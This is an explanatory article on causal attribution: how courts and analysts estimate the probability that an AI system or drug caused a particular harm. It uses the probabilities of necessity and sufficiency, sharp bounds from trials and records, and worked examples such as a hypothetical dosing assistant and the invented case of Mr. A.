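# Estimating the probability that an AI system caused a particular harm

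## What it means to say that a system caused a particular harm

Causal attribution is the task of deciding what caused a harm that has already happened. Courts do it when they award damages, regulators when they investigate a product, and auditors when they write up an incident. When the suspected cause is an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the two sides may well agree that a person used the system and came to harm, but disagree about whether the use led to the harm. The formal answer is the probability that the harm would not have happened without the system. This probability is unusual because nobody can observe what would have happened without the system. The ideas behind it come from law, statistics and epidemiology (the study of disease in populations). They are older than modern AI, and many of the standard examples concern drugs.

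### Three causal questions

Someone who asks whether an AI system caused a harm may be asking whether that kind of system can cause that kind of harm, how often it does, or whether it did so in this case.

Lawyers distinguish between general causation, which means that a defendant's product could have caused the plaintiff's injury, and specific causation, which means that it actually did (Wong, Gostin and Cabrera, 2025, *Reference Guide on Medical Testimony*, a chapter of the manual that US federal judges consult on scientific evidence). Toxicologists also distinguish between hazard and risk. In the same manual, *Reference Guide on Toxicology* (Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin, 2025) defines a hazard as the ability of a chemical to produce a certain toxic effect, and a risk as the likelihood that the effect will occur in given circumstances, which also depends on the amount and length of exposure.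 Water, for example, is toxic in large enough quantities, but drinking a glass of it poses little risk.

A plaintiff in a US drug case has to establish both general and specific causation. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a 2014 lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The court held that the plaintiffs had not established general causation for daily doses of 10, 20 or 40 mg, though it was willing to consider it for 80 mg. It also held that they had not established specific causation in the two test cases.

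Evidence about AI systems often helps answer only one of the three questions. A tester who coaxes a chatbot into recommending a lethal dose has shown that the chatbot can do so. Incident counts, compared with the number of users, give some idea of how often it happens. A tribunal could have both kinds of evidence and still not know whether a particular hospitalized user would have stayed well without the chatbot. Epidemiologists have long faced the same limit. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) explains that the field deals with whether an agent can cause disease and does not focus on whether it did so in one individual.

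Dawid and Musio explain why the question about an individual case is a harder kind of question. Suppose a woman is considering Lipitor and wants to know whether she will develop diabetes. That is a future event, and data on similar women who did and did not take the drug give her a probability for it under each choice. Now suppose that she took the drug for three years, developed diabetes, and asks whether the drug was the reason. She already knows that she took it and that she is ill, so no event is left to predict. The remaining unknown is how those two events are related.

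### The but-for test and the standard of proof

To decide whether a defendant caused a harm, courts usually ask whether the harm would have occurred but for what the defendant did. Gorsuch (2020), writing for the US Supreme Court in the employment case *Bostock v. Clayton County*, explained that this but-for test works by altering a single factor and checking whether the result would have been different. A factor that passes is called a but-for cause.

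An event can have many but-for causes. Gorsuch gives the example of a collision at a junction where the defendant ran a red light and the plaintiff failed to signal a turn. If the crash needed both mistakes, each is a but-for cause, so a probability of causation is not a share of the blame. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) describes a man with lung cancer who has smoked for 20 years and lived beside a busy road. The probability that smoking caused his cancer and the probability that air pollution caused it may add up to more than 1, since both can be causes. Similarly, if the probability that an AI system caused a harm is 0.9, the probability that the company that installed it caused the harm can be more than 0.1.

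The test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the harm alone, because neither passes it. Theorists have developed the notion of an actual cause to deal with such cases. Passing the test is also not enough to establish liability. In an ordinary negligence claim, the plaintiff must also show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the damage was not too remote.

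In civil cases, the court must usually find it "more likely than not" that the defendant caused the harm. US lawyers also call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and English lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. Medical experts in the United States sometimes testify to a "reasonable medical certainty", which most courts treat as the same standard, according to Wong and colleagues, although it sounds stricter. They quote a 2005 ruling by a federal court in Virginia that an expert must say negligence was the more likely cause of an injury, not just that it "might or may have" caused it. The natural numerical version of the standard is a probability above 0.5, so a difference as small as that between 0.49 and 0.51 can decide whether a plaintiff recovers.

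### Setting a variable by hand

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if one thing had been different and the rest had been left as it was. Giving it a definite meaning requires a rule for working out the consequences of the change, and much of the literature uses a structural causal model for this. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe such a model as a set of variables, some of which take their values from outside the model, while an equation determines each of the others. To find out what would have happened if a variable X had had a different value, one replaces the equation for X with that value and solves the remaining equations again.

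Suppose an AI assistant advises people on how much of a medicine to take at home, and the harm is an accidental overdose. Let X indicate whether a person uses the assistant and Y whether the person overdoses. Let U stand for everything else about the person that matters, such as body weight, eyesight and the habit of reading labels. The model has an equation Y = f(X, U). It also has an equation for X, because people do not use the assistant at random. For example, people who already mix up their pills may be the most likely to ask it for help.

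Striking out the equation for X removes that tendency. An analyst who only compared users with non-users would leave it in, and might blame the assistant for overdoses that muddled people would have had anyway. Statisticians call this problem confounding. Dawid and Musio describe the same problem for medicines, where a patient's wish for a treatment may be a sign of poor health.

The calculation for a single past case has three steps. First, the analyst revises the probabilities of the possible values of U, given that this person used the assistant and overdosed. Someone who overdosed is more likely than average to have a value of U that leads to overdose. Second, the analyst sets X to "did not use the assistant". Third, the analyst solves for Y again, using the revised probabilities for U. The probability that Y is now "no overdose" is the probability that the assistant was a but-for cause.

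The procedure requires U to be the same in the real world and the imagined one, and to be complete enough that U and X together determine what happens. Nobody could list everything that belongs in U, and Dawid and Musio acknowledge that these requirements are demanding.

### Four types of people

Fortunately nobody has to. If the person either uses the assistant or does not, and either overdoses or does not, then all the detail in U can make only four kinds of difference. Suppose that 1,000 people divide like this:

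| Type | With the assistant | Without it | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed either way | overdose | overdose | 10 |
| Harmed only with the system | overdose | no overdose | 20 |
| Harmed only without the system | no overdose | overdose | 5 |
| Never harmed | no overdose | no overdose | 965 |

The people in the third row are easy to forget. They would have misread the label, and the assistant puts them right.

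Three probabilities follow from a division of this kind. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) defines them using x for "the person was exposed", x′ for "the person was not exposed", y for "the harm occurred" and y′ for "the harm did not occur". Y(x) is the outcome the person would have with the exposure, and Y(x′) is the outcome without it.

The probability of necessity, PN, is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both occurred:

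PN = P(Y(x′) = y′ | x, y)

The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the probability that the suspected cause would have produced the harm in a case where neither was present:

PS = P(Y(x) = y | x′, y′)

The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS, is the probability that the harm occurs with the suspected cause and does not occur without it:

PNS = P(Y(x) = y and Y(x′) = y′)

PN, which Dawid and many others call the probability of causation, is the relevant quantity in a lawsuit. Tian and Pearl suggest PS for a policy maker who wants to know how an exposure would affect healthy people who have not been exposed.

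To quantify these, suppose that a coin toss decides who gets the assistant. On average, each type then makes up the same proportion of both groups as it does in the table. The literature calls this no confounding, meaning that exposed and unexposed people would have fared alike under the same treatment.

A person who had the assistant and overdosed must be one of the 10 who overdose either way or the 20 who overdose only with the assistant, because the other 970 do not overdose when they have it. PN is therefore 20/30, or about 0.67, so the assistant was a cause on a more-likely-than-not standard.

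A person who went without the assistant and did not overdose belongs to either the 20 or the 965, so PS is 20/985, or about 0.02. PNS is the share of the whole population that overdoses only with the assistant, regardless of whether they actually used it. That share is 20/1,000, or exactly 0.02. PS and PNS are nearly equal here because almost everybody is safe without the assistant.

Tian and Pearl also give an equation that ties the three together:

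PNS = P(x,y)·PN + P(x′,y′)·PS

The formula holds because everyone whom the assistant alone would harm either got the assistant and overdosed or did not get it and stayed well. PN is their share of the exposed people who came to harm, and PS is their share of the unexposed people who stayed well. If a fair coin decides who gets the assistant, P(x,y) is half of 30/1,000, or 0.015, and P(x′,y′) is half of 985/1,000, or 0.4925. Multiplying P(x,y) by PN gives 0.01, and multiplying P(x′,y′) by PS also gives 0.01, for a total of 0.02. Of the 20 vulnerable people, 10 got the assistant and overdosed, and the other 10 did not get it and stayed well.

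Without the coin toss, PN could be different for the same 1,000 people. If all 20 people who would overdose only after using the assistant chose to use it, along with just 5 of the 10 who would overdose either way, PN among the users would be 20/25, or 0.8.

The example also separates the three causal questions. The assistant can cause overdoses, as it does in 20 people. It would cause an overdose in 2% of this population. If a user has overdosed, the probability that the assistant caused it is about 67%. The overdose rate, by contrast, rises by 1.5 percentage points, from 1.5% without the assistant (10 + 5 people) to 3% with it (10 + 20). The rise is less than 2 points because the 5 people whom the assistant protects offset 5 of those it harms.

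Because of that offset, an AI system can reduce harm overall and still be the probable cause of a particular harm. Suppose the assistant protected 50 people instead of 5, with the other two harmed groups unchanged. Using it would then halve the overdose rate, from 6% to 3%, and a regulator might reasonably encourage its use. PN would still be 20/30, so the assistant would still probably have caused the overdose before the court.

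### Compared with what?

All of these numbers rest on the assumption that the alternative to the assistant was no assistant, but other alternatives were possible. Under the but-for test, a court imagines one thing changed, but the test doesn't specify what to change it to. Dawid and colleagues give the example of Ann, who took two aspirins for a headache and recovered. Otherwise, she might have taken no aspirin, or three, or some paracetamol instead, or just wrapped her head in a wet towel and lain down. The question of whether the aspirins cured her has no precise meaning until someone specifies the alternative. Naming the product is not enough, because dose and duration can also vary. Dawid and Musio point out that one may ask whether a patient's diabetes came from taking 80 mg of Lipitor instead of none, or instead of 40 mg, or from taking it for three years instead of two.

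An AI system is usually compared with no system at all, a safer version of the same system, or a human doing the same job. For the same harm, PN can be near 0 or near 1 depending on which comparison is used. Suppose that a user asks the dosing assistant how much to take, and the assistant looks up the dose in a reference table that every pharmacist in the country uses. Because of a misprint in the table, the user takes ten times the proper dose and ends up in hospital. With no system, the user would have followed the bottle's label, which was correct, so PN is near 1. A human pharmacist would have given the user the same wrong dose from the same table, so PN is near 0 under that comparison. A safer version of the assistant that checked the table against the label would have caught the error, so PN is again near 1.

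The effect can also go in the opposite direction. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses an autonomous system to read brain scans. The system is more accurate than human readers overall, but it misses an operable tumour in one patient, who dies. The family and the hospital agree that the patient would probably have lived if a human had made the diagnosis. PN is therefore high when the system is compared with a human reader, but it would be low compared with no reading at all, since nobody would have found the tumour. The hospital argues that the comparison should include only outcomes that were possible under its policy of using the system, because that policy was the best available.

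Beckers and colleagues build their account of harm around disputes of this sort. They assign every outcome a utility between 0 and 1, for how good it is for the person, and set a default utility against which to measure what happened. An event harms a person if the outcome's utility is below the default and the event, rather than some alternative event, caused that outcome rather than a better one. For example, whether a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter depends on the default. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the default is to receive a tip, so the customer harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the customer merely fails to confer a benefit.

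On this account the family and the hospital disagree about the default. Another approach, similar to one proposed by Richens, Beard and Thompson, is to fix a default action, such as following the accepted guidelines, and compare what was done with that. Beckers and colleagues object with the case of a doctor who follows the guidelines in prescribing a medicine to a patient who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If prescribing the medicine is the default action, the prescription is compared with itself and the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong. The hospital's argument looks open to the same objection. The hospital used the best available reader, which is a good reason to think it was not at fault but a much weaker reason to deny that this patient would have lived with a different reader.

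The list of alternatives can be as contentious as the default. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car is eight seconds away from a stationary car on a highway. Its design allows a human driver ten seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. Staying on course would have injured him much more severely. The manufacturer gave the system only those two options, but Bob says there was a third: the car could have alerted him, and he would have swerved around the obstacle. Beckers and colleagues set the utility of the worst crash at 0, the fence at 0.5 and no injury at 1. If the default is no injury, their definition counts hitting the fence as a harm with or without Bob's option, for reasons that come from the theory of actual causation. They call a harm strict only if the alternative would not have left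 the person worse off. Bob's injury is therefore a strict harm only if his third option is included and he is as good a driver as he believes.

They do not say which side is right, and they present this as a strength because the model at least shows where the two sides disagree. The tribunal must still decide whether a manufacturer ought to have given its car a third option, since no amount of crash data can establish that. A PN is incomplete unless the expert who reports it also names the comparison system.

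Besides naming the replacement, one must decide what else the imagined world has in common with the real one. Dawid and Musio call this choice "a matter of imagination rather than science". Their example is the lawsuits in which US states claimed the extra cost of treating smokers from tobacco companies, on the ground that the companies had kept quiet about the dangers. Had the companies spoken up, many people would have stopped smoking and lived longer, and might have cost the health services more, so a literal comparison could show that the companies' silence saved money. The states seem to need a comparison with a world in which people live exactly as long as they did but in better health, even though the silence affected how long they lived.

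Chance raises the same problem. In the dosing assistant example, people might not come in fixed types. Everyone might instead have the same 3% risk of overdose with the assistant and 1.5% risk without it, depending on luck on the day. If luck operates afresh in the imagined world, as one of the models that Dawid and Musio describe allows, then a user who overdosed would have had a 98.5% chance of avoiding an overdose without the assistant. PN was 67% in the earlier example, which had the same overdose rates.

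### What one person's record can show

Suppose that the parties have settled all of this, and that people do fall into the four types. It would be convenient to look up which type the injured person belongs to. The record of one person's case gives two facts, whether the person used the system and whether the harm occurred, and every combination of the two fits two types:

| What the record contains | Types that fit it |
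|---|---|
| Used the system, came to harm | harmed either way, or harmed only with the system |
| Used the system, no harm | harmed only without the system, or never harmed |
| Did not use it, came to harm | harmed either way, or harmed only without the system |
| Did not use it, no harm | harmed only with the system, or never harmed |

A type consists of two outcomes, one with the system and one without it, and a person lives through only one of them. The other is counterfactual, and trying the alternative later does not recover it. A user who gives up the assistant next month will be a month older and will remember the overdose, which may make them more careful with the pills. A more detailed record of the person may make one of the two types more plausible, and data on many other people can often confine PN to a range, but the record cannot include the outcome that never happened. In the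 example, 10 people overdose either way and 20 overdose only with the assistant, but once they have used it, all 30 records show the same thing, that the person used the assistant and overdosed.

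## A lawsuit over a drug: what trials and health records can prove

One person's record cannot reveal that person's type, but data on many people can rule out some of the possibilities. The cleanest data come from a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the exposure. Suppose that in a trial of the dosing assistant, 30 people in every 1,000 overdose with it and 15 in every 1,000 without it. The population described earlier would produce exactly these rates, but so would many others:

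| Number of people per 1,000 | Largest overlap | Earlier example | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed either way | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Harmed only with the assistant | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| Harmed only without it | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Never harmed | 970 | 965 | 955 |
| **PN** | **0.5** | **0.67** | **1** |

A bigger trial would not help choose between the columns. Each participant either has the assistant or goes without it, so nobody can see how many of the 30 who overdose with it would also have overdosed without it. That overlap can be anything from 0 to 15 people, so PN can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Statisticians call a quantity identified if the data and the stated assumptions fix it at a single value. PN is not identified here, and random sampling inside a language model leaves a similar gap. The trial does give sharp bounds, the narrowest range that the data and assumptions allow.

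### Eight unknown probabilities

Outside a trial, people decide for themselves whether to use a product, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Tian and Pearl allow for this by splitting each of the four types in two. If the exposure is a drug and the harm is death, there are eight unknown probabilities, which add up to 1:

| Type | Chose the drug | Did not choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Dies either way | a | e |
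| Dies only with the drug | b | f |
| Dies only without the drug | c | g |
| Survives either way | d | h |

Someone who chose the drug and died belongs to group a or group b. The drug was a but-for cause of death only in group b, so PN is b/(a + b).

Health records cover people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. They give the shares of people who took the drug and died (a + b), took it and survived (c + d), went without it and died (e + g), and went without it and survived (f + h). A trial gives the death rate if everyone took the drug (a + b + e + f) and if nobody did (a + c + e + g).

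A computer can find the exact smallest and largest values of b that satisfy all these equations, with no letter below zero, because this is a standard kind of problem called a linear programme. Tian and Pearl used a program by Alexander Balke that solves it in symbols and returns a formula. The search covers every possible set of eight probabilities, so the bounds are sharp.

Neither source of data restricts PN by itself. A trial mixes people who would have chosen the drug with people who would not, and cannot tell them apart. Health records contain nothing about how the choosers would have fared without the drug. Together, however, they give:

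PN ≥ [P(y) − P(Y(x′) = y)] / P(x,y)

PN ≤ [P(Y(x′) = y′) − P(x′,y′)] / P(x,y)

Here P(y) is the overall death rate in the records and P(Y(x′) = y) is the trial's death rate without the drug. The lower bound is 0 if the first formula gives a negative number, and the upper bound is 1 if the second gives a number above 1.

The lower bound comes from subtracting e + g, the share of people in the records who went without the drug and died, from the trial's death rate without the drug, a + c + e + g. The difference, a + c, is the share of all people who chose the drug and would have died without it. Deaths among the choosers that would have happened anyway can make up at most this share, so the drug must have caused at least the rest of the choosers' deaths.

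The drug cannot have killed more choosers than would have survived without it, b + d, which sets the upper bound. When the harm is rare, nearly all the choosers would have survived without the drug, so the upper bound is 1 and only the lower bound matters. Neither formula uses the death rate among trial participants who took the drug.

### The case of Mr. A

Tian and Pearl apply these formulas to an invented lawsuit. Mr. A took a drug to relieve a symptom of his disease and died, and the manufacturer is now accused of causing his death. The court has these figures, per 1,000 patients:

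| | Trial, with the drug | Trial, without it | Records, chose the drug | Records, did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Survived | 984 | 986 | 998 | 972 |

The manufacturer cites the trial to argue that the drug raises the death rate only slightly. The plaintiff replies that the trial describes patients in general, whereas Mr. A chose to take the drug himself and died after taking it. The manufacturer answers that claims about what would have happened otherwise are metaphysics. It adds that the health records are biased, since incurable patients might be more inclined to take a drug that relieves their symptoms.

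Among 2,000 patients in the records, half chose the drug. According to the trial, 14 in every 1,000, or 28 of these 2,000, would die if none of them took it. But 28 of the patients who went without the drug did die, which accounts for all the deaths expected without it. So none of the choosers would have died without the drug, and it killed the two choosers who died. The formula gives a lower bound of (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1. PN cannot exceed 1, so it is exactly 1, and the plaintiff wins.

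The attributable fraction from the trial alone, which is the share of harm among the exposed that exceeds the unexposed rate, is (16 − 14)/16 = 0.125. A court that mistook this for the PN would have reached the opposite conclusion and ruled for the manufacturer.

The two answers differ because, in this example, terminally ill patients avoided the drug. The manufacturer was right that patients who choose the drug differ from other patients, though it guessed the direction wrongly. That difference is no reason to discard the records. Shu and Li (2026) point out in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* that records add information to a trial only if people's choices are related to how they would respond.

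The same data can also be used to bound the risk for a living patient. Tian and Pearl imagine Mr. B, who has gone without the drug, has survived, and is thinking of starting it. His risk of death if he takes it is the probability of sufficiency, which the combined data place between 0.2% and 3.1%. The death rates among people who chose the drug (0.2%) and people given it in the trial (1.6%) don't measure his risk, because nobody has studied the group he belongs to, patients who went without the drug and survived.

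### How much rests on a few deaths

Tian and Pearl admit they contrived the numbers. They say the drug was certainly responsible "barring sample errors", which is a large exception.

The finding that PN is 1 depends on an exact match between the health records and the trial. The records show 28 deaths among patients who went without the drug, and the trial's untreated death rate of 14 per 1,000 also implies 28 deaths if none of the 2,000 patients had taken it. PN would still be 1 if one chooser had died, or ten, instead of two. But if 15 per 1,000 had died in the trial's untreated group, 30 of the 2,000 patients would have died without the drug, 2 more than the 28. The two choosers who died might have been those 2, so the lower bound on PN would fall from 1 to 0. If the court also assumed that the drug never saves anyone, PN would be exactly 0, meaning that the drug certainly caused neither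 death.

With 13 deaths instead of 14, the figures would contradict each other. They would imply that only 26 of the 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken the drug, but 28 had already died without it. Either chance would have distorted the rates, or the trial and the records would have covered different kinds of patients.

Chance can easily produce differences of this size in a group of 1,000. The standard error, which is how far a result typically varies by chance, is about 3.7 deaths. The heading of Tian and Pearl's table gives the deaths "in thousands", which would mean about a million patients in each group. Even with groups that large, a change of one standard error in the trial's untreated group would move the lower bound by about 0.12.

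*General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) works out how much data such bounds require. Even in the worst case, 1,921 people in the trial and 1,921 in the records are enough to estimate the bounds on the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. In the paper's simulations, about 500 people in each worked well.

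Estimating PN requires much more data, because its formula divides by P(x,y), the share of people who both used the product and came to harm. In Mr. A's case that share is 0.001, so any error in the numerator becomes a thousand times larger. Estimating the lower bound to within 0.05 would take about 21 million people in the trial's untreated group, even if the records had no errors. The method therefore needs the most data for rare harms, which are often the subject of lawsuits.

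### Why a relative risk above 2 is enough

Often only one kind of data is available, and then PN can be bounded only with an assumption. The usual one is no confounding, and the lower bound then becomes:

PN ≥ 1 − 1/RR

RR is the relative risk, the rate of harm among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. The attributable fraction is 1 − 1/RR. If RR is above 2, the attributable fraction is above one half, so PN is too.

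US courts have often used an RR above 2 as a criterion for legal responsibility, and Tian and Pearl confirm that such a figure meets the more-likely-than-not standard if there is no confounding. *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Murtas, Dawid and Musio, 2016) gives an example. In a trial, 30 of 100 people who take a drug die, as do 12 of 100 who don't. Ann, who resembles the participants, took the drug and died. RR is 2.5, so PN is between 0.60 and 1, which is high enough for her family to meet the standard.

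If the assumption fails, RR could be 3 even though PN is 0, for example if the dosing assistant harmed nobody but mainly attracted people who were already prone to overdose. People also dispute whether a figure for a group applies to any one member at all, especially in compensation for workers with cancer.

An RR below 2, however, does not disprove causation. Suppose 30 people in 1,000 come to harm with a product and 20 without it, so RR is 1.5. If those 20 would come to harm either way, PN is 10/30, or about 0.33. But if the product harms 30 people who would have been safe without it and protects a different 20, PN is 1. The version of the dosing assistant that protected 50 people had an RR of 0.5 and a PN of 0.67. Tian and Pearl call the courts' rule conservative because courts that follow it can turn away plaintiffs whose injuries the defendant probably caused.

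The upper bound seldom helps a defendant either. Without confounding, it is below 1 only when the rates of harm with and without the exposure add up to more than 100%. In one of Murtas and colleagues' examples, 78 of 100 exposed people and 32 of 100 unexposed people die, and the upper bound is 0.88. For a harm that affects 3% of users, it is 1. So a trial that finds a low RR may leave a plaintiff without proof, but it does not show that the product probably did not cause the harm.

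### Assuming that the product never helps

To get a single number instead of a range, the parties need another assumption, monotonicity, which means that the exposure never prevents the harm in anyone. Nobody then belongs to the type harmed only without the exposure, so c and g in the table of eight are zero and PN equals its lower bound. If there is also no confounding, PN equals 1 − 1/RR.

Epidemiologists often treat the attributable fraction as the probability of causation without comment. Tian and Pearl object to calling it that, because without both assumptions the fraction only compares two rates.

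Under monotonicity alone, PN is the attributable fraction in the records plus a correction for confounding:

PN = [P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / P(y|x) + [P(y|x′) − P(Y(x′) = y)] / P(x,y)

P(y|x) and P(y|x′) are the rates of harm among people who chose the exposure and people who did not. The correction can be very large. In Mr. A's case, the death rate was 0.002 among patients who chose the drug and 0.028 among those who did not, so the attributable fraction in the records is −13, which cannot be a probability. The correction is (0.028 − 0.014)/0.001 = 14, and adding it gives 1.

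Tian and Pearl summarise what each combination of data and assumptions gives for PN:

| Assumptions | Trial only | Records only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confounding and monotonicity | 1 − 1/RR | 1 − 1/RR | 1 − 1/RR |
| No confounding | a range starting at 1 − 1/RR | the same range | the same range |
| Monotonicity | nothing | nothing | the corrected fraction |
| Neither | nothing | nothing | a range |

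In the second row, the range starts at 0 if RR is below 1.

Monotonicity is plausible for some poisons, but it is harder to believe of an AI system that gives advice, since such a product is usually meant to give at least some users good advice. Assuming monotonicity reduces PN to the lowest value the data allow, which favors the defendant, but a company that relies on this assumption must argue that its product never protected anyone from the harm in question.

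The combined data can sometimes refute the assumption that a product never prevents the harm. If the assumption is true, the overall rate of harm in the records must lie between the trial's rate without the product and its rate with it. In Mr. A's case the overall rate is 15 per 1,000, which lies between 14 and 16, so the data fit the assumption. If 17 per 1,000 had died in the trial's untreated group, the overall rate would have fallen outside the range, and either the drug sometimes saves lives or the trial and the records describe different populations. Data that fit the assumption do little to prove it, because a drug that saves some people and kills others can produce the same figures.

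### Narrowing the range

Trials and health records usually include characteristics such as age, as well as exposure and outcome. Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, use such characteristics to divide people into groups, compute the bounds within each group and then average them. The averaged bounds are never wider than the original ones and are sometimes much narrower.

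Suppose that the trial of the dosing assistant had equal numbers of people over and under 65, and produced these overdoses per 1,000 participants:

| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 28 | 5 |
| Under 65 | 2 | 10 |
| Everyone | 30 | 15 |

From the totals, at least 15 of the 30 people who overdose with the assistant would have been safe without it, so PN is at least 0.5. Splitting the results by age raises this minimum. At least 23 of the 28 over-65s who overdose would have been safe, so PN is at least 23/30, or about 0.77, for all users who overdosed, and at least 23/28, or about 0.82, for a plaintiff over 65. For a younger plaintiff, the trial does not establish a minimum above zero, because the assistant reduces overdoses in that group.

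The average lower bound improved here because the assistant raises the risk in one group and lowers it in the other. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (Deja, 2026) cites a proof by Dawid and Musio that the average lower bound stays the same if RR is on the same side of 1 in every group. Even then, the bound for a plaintiff whose group is known may be higher or lower than the average.

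Dividing people more finely soon leaves too few in many of the groups. Deja describes an earlier simulation with 15 yes-or-no characteristics and ten million people, half of them in an experiment and half in records. Only 529 of the 32,768 possible combinations appeared more than 1,300 times in both halves. Deja proves that 16 groups are always enough. The lower bound on PNS is the largest of four expressions and the upper bound is the smallest of four, which makes 16 possible pairs. People for whom the same pair applies can be grouped together without widening the range.

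In practice an analyst has to estimate which people belong in the same group. Deja's method, which groups people with similar patterns of choice and outcome, achieved 80% to 85% of the possible narrowing in simulations with 1,500 people. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be one that chance has inflated, so an estimated lower bound is often too high, which favours the plaintiff. Deja's remedy is to choose the expression using one half of the data and calculate it from the other half.

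Information about how the harm came about is less useful to a plaintiff. A mediator is a step between exposure and harm, such as the intensity of chemotherapy that a specialist prescribes. Murtas and colleagues show that data on a mediator never raise the lower bound on PN, though they can reduce the upper bound. In one example, the upper bound falls from 1 to 0.81 and the lower bound stays at 0.65. In another, the formula that uses the mediator gives an upper bound of 0.95, higher than the 0.88 obtained without it, so Murtas and colleagues advise computing both and keeping the smaller.

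Sometimes the legal question is how an exposure led to the harm. Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky (2024), in *Mediated probabilities of causation*, discuss the claim that Harvard's admissions officers gave Asian American applicants worse personality ratings and rejected them on that basis. For a person who had the exposure, the mediator (such as the worse rating) and the harm, they define a total probability that the exposure caused the harm. They divide it into an indirect part, which runs through the mediator, and a direct part.

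Suppose that 40% of the dosing assistant's users skip the leaflet in the medicine box, compared with 10% of other people. Overdose rates are as follows:

| | Skipped the leaflet | Read it |
|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 6% | 1.5% |
| Without it | 3% | 1% |

The plaintiff used the assistant, skipped the leaflet and overdosed. The probability that the assistant made the plaintiff skip the leaflet is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. The probability that skipping it then caused the overdose is 1 − 1.5/6 = 0.75. Their product, about 0.56, is the probability that the assistant caused the overdose indirectly, by making the plaintiff skip the leaflet.

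The total is a weighted average of two chances of avoiding the overdose. With probability 0.75 the plaintiff would otherwise have read the leaflet, and the chance would have been 1 − 1/6. With probability 0.25 the plaintiff would have skipped it anyway, and the chance would have been 1 − 3/6. The total is therefore 0.75, which leaves about 0.19 for the direct part.

These figures require strong assumptions. Monotonicity must hold at nearly every step. After adjustment for measured characteristics, whether a person would skip the leaflet must also be unrelated to how that person would respond to skipping it. Even a randomised experiment cannot guarantee this second assumption. For some disputes, Rubinstein and colleagues offer a safer alternative, which is to estimate only the probability that the exposure caused the mediator. This is easier, and the indirect probability cannot exceed it,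 so if it is below the legal threshold, the indirect probability is too.

Without a trial, an expert can estimate how bad the confounding might be. Peña (2023), in *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies*, supposes that some hidden characteristic affects both who gets a treatment and who survives. The expert supplies rough guesses for the highest and lowest survival rates across the groups defined by that characteristic. In Peña's example, these guesses narrow the range for PNS from 0–0.79 to 0.15–0.65. If the true rates in those groups were known, the range would be 0.30–0.42.

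The same reasoning gives a lower bound for PN. Suppose that 30 in 1,000 users come to harm, and the expert is confident that no hidden group would have a risk above 12 in 1,000 without the product. Then PN is at least 1 − 12/30 = 0.6. The opposing side can challenge the figure of 12 more easily than a bare assertion that confounding is unimportant.

Experts can also make assumptions about how a person's outcomes with and without the exposure are related. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) extends PN to harms that come in degrees, such as days in hospital, and expresses this relation as a single number that the analyst can vary. Even a weak assumption, that people who would do badly without the exposure also tend to do badly with it, can narrow the range of possible values for PN substantially. For a rare yes-or-no harm, though, the range barely narrows. If 15 in 1,000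 people overdose without the assistant, the assumption lowers the upper bound on PN only from 1 to 0.985.

Knowing which variables influence which can also narrow the bounds. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) adds this knowledge, even when it is incomplete, to the linear programme as extra constraints.

### More than two versions

Real products come in several doses or versions, and harms have several degrees. The linear programme still works in principle, but it grows very quickly. With n possible exposures and n possible outcomes, it has nⁿ × n unknowns, which is 8 when n is 2, 1,024 when n is 4 and 100 billion when n is 10.

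Shu and two colleagues had found formulas that give valid bounds for any n. They had checked by computer that the bounds were sharp for three and four values, but could not prove it in general. Shu and Li proved it in October 2026. They first showed that most of the unknowns can be merged without changing the answer. For the lower bound, they then treated probability as a flow through a network and used a classic theorem that gives the maximum flow. A single formula now gives the sharp bounds for every question of this kind about a discrete exposure and outcome, as long as the only information comes from a trial and records.

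This matters for AI systems because the outcome of a case can depend on which system is used for comparison. Suppose that of 1,000 people, 400 use the current version of an assistant, 300 use an older and safer version, and 300 use neither. Twelve users of the current version and 6 users of the safer version come to harm. A trial shows that 10 of the 1,000 would come to harm if everyone used the safer version. Six of those 10 already use it, so only 4 of the other 700 would come to harm with it. At least 8 of the 12 harmed users of the current version would therefore have been unharmed with the safer one. This puts PN, compared with the safer version, between 0.67 (8/12) and 1. Comparing the current version with no assistant would require a trial group that had no assistant.

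### What an AI company would need

To compute the lower bound on PN for its own product, a company would need three figures: the rate of harm when people are assigned the comparison system, the share of people who choose the product and come to harm, and the share who do without it and come to harm. The first figure calls for a randomised test. The bound does not use the rate of harm among people assigned to the product, so the test need not make anybody use a system the company suspects is dangerous.

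Ordinary usage logs are not enough, because they record who used the product and the responses they received, but seldom whether a user later went to hospital. They also contain nothing about people who didn't use the product. The company would have to follow up both groups, perhaps through surveys or health records.

The test and the records must also describe the same population. Deja ensures this with a randomised preference trial, in which participants are randomly assigned to use the product, go without it, or choose for themselves. Political scientists have used a similar design to study partisan media in an online sample of 7,298 people.

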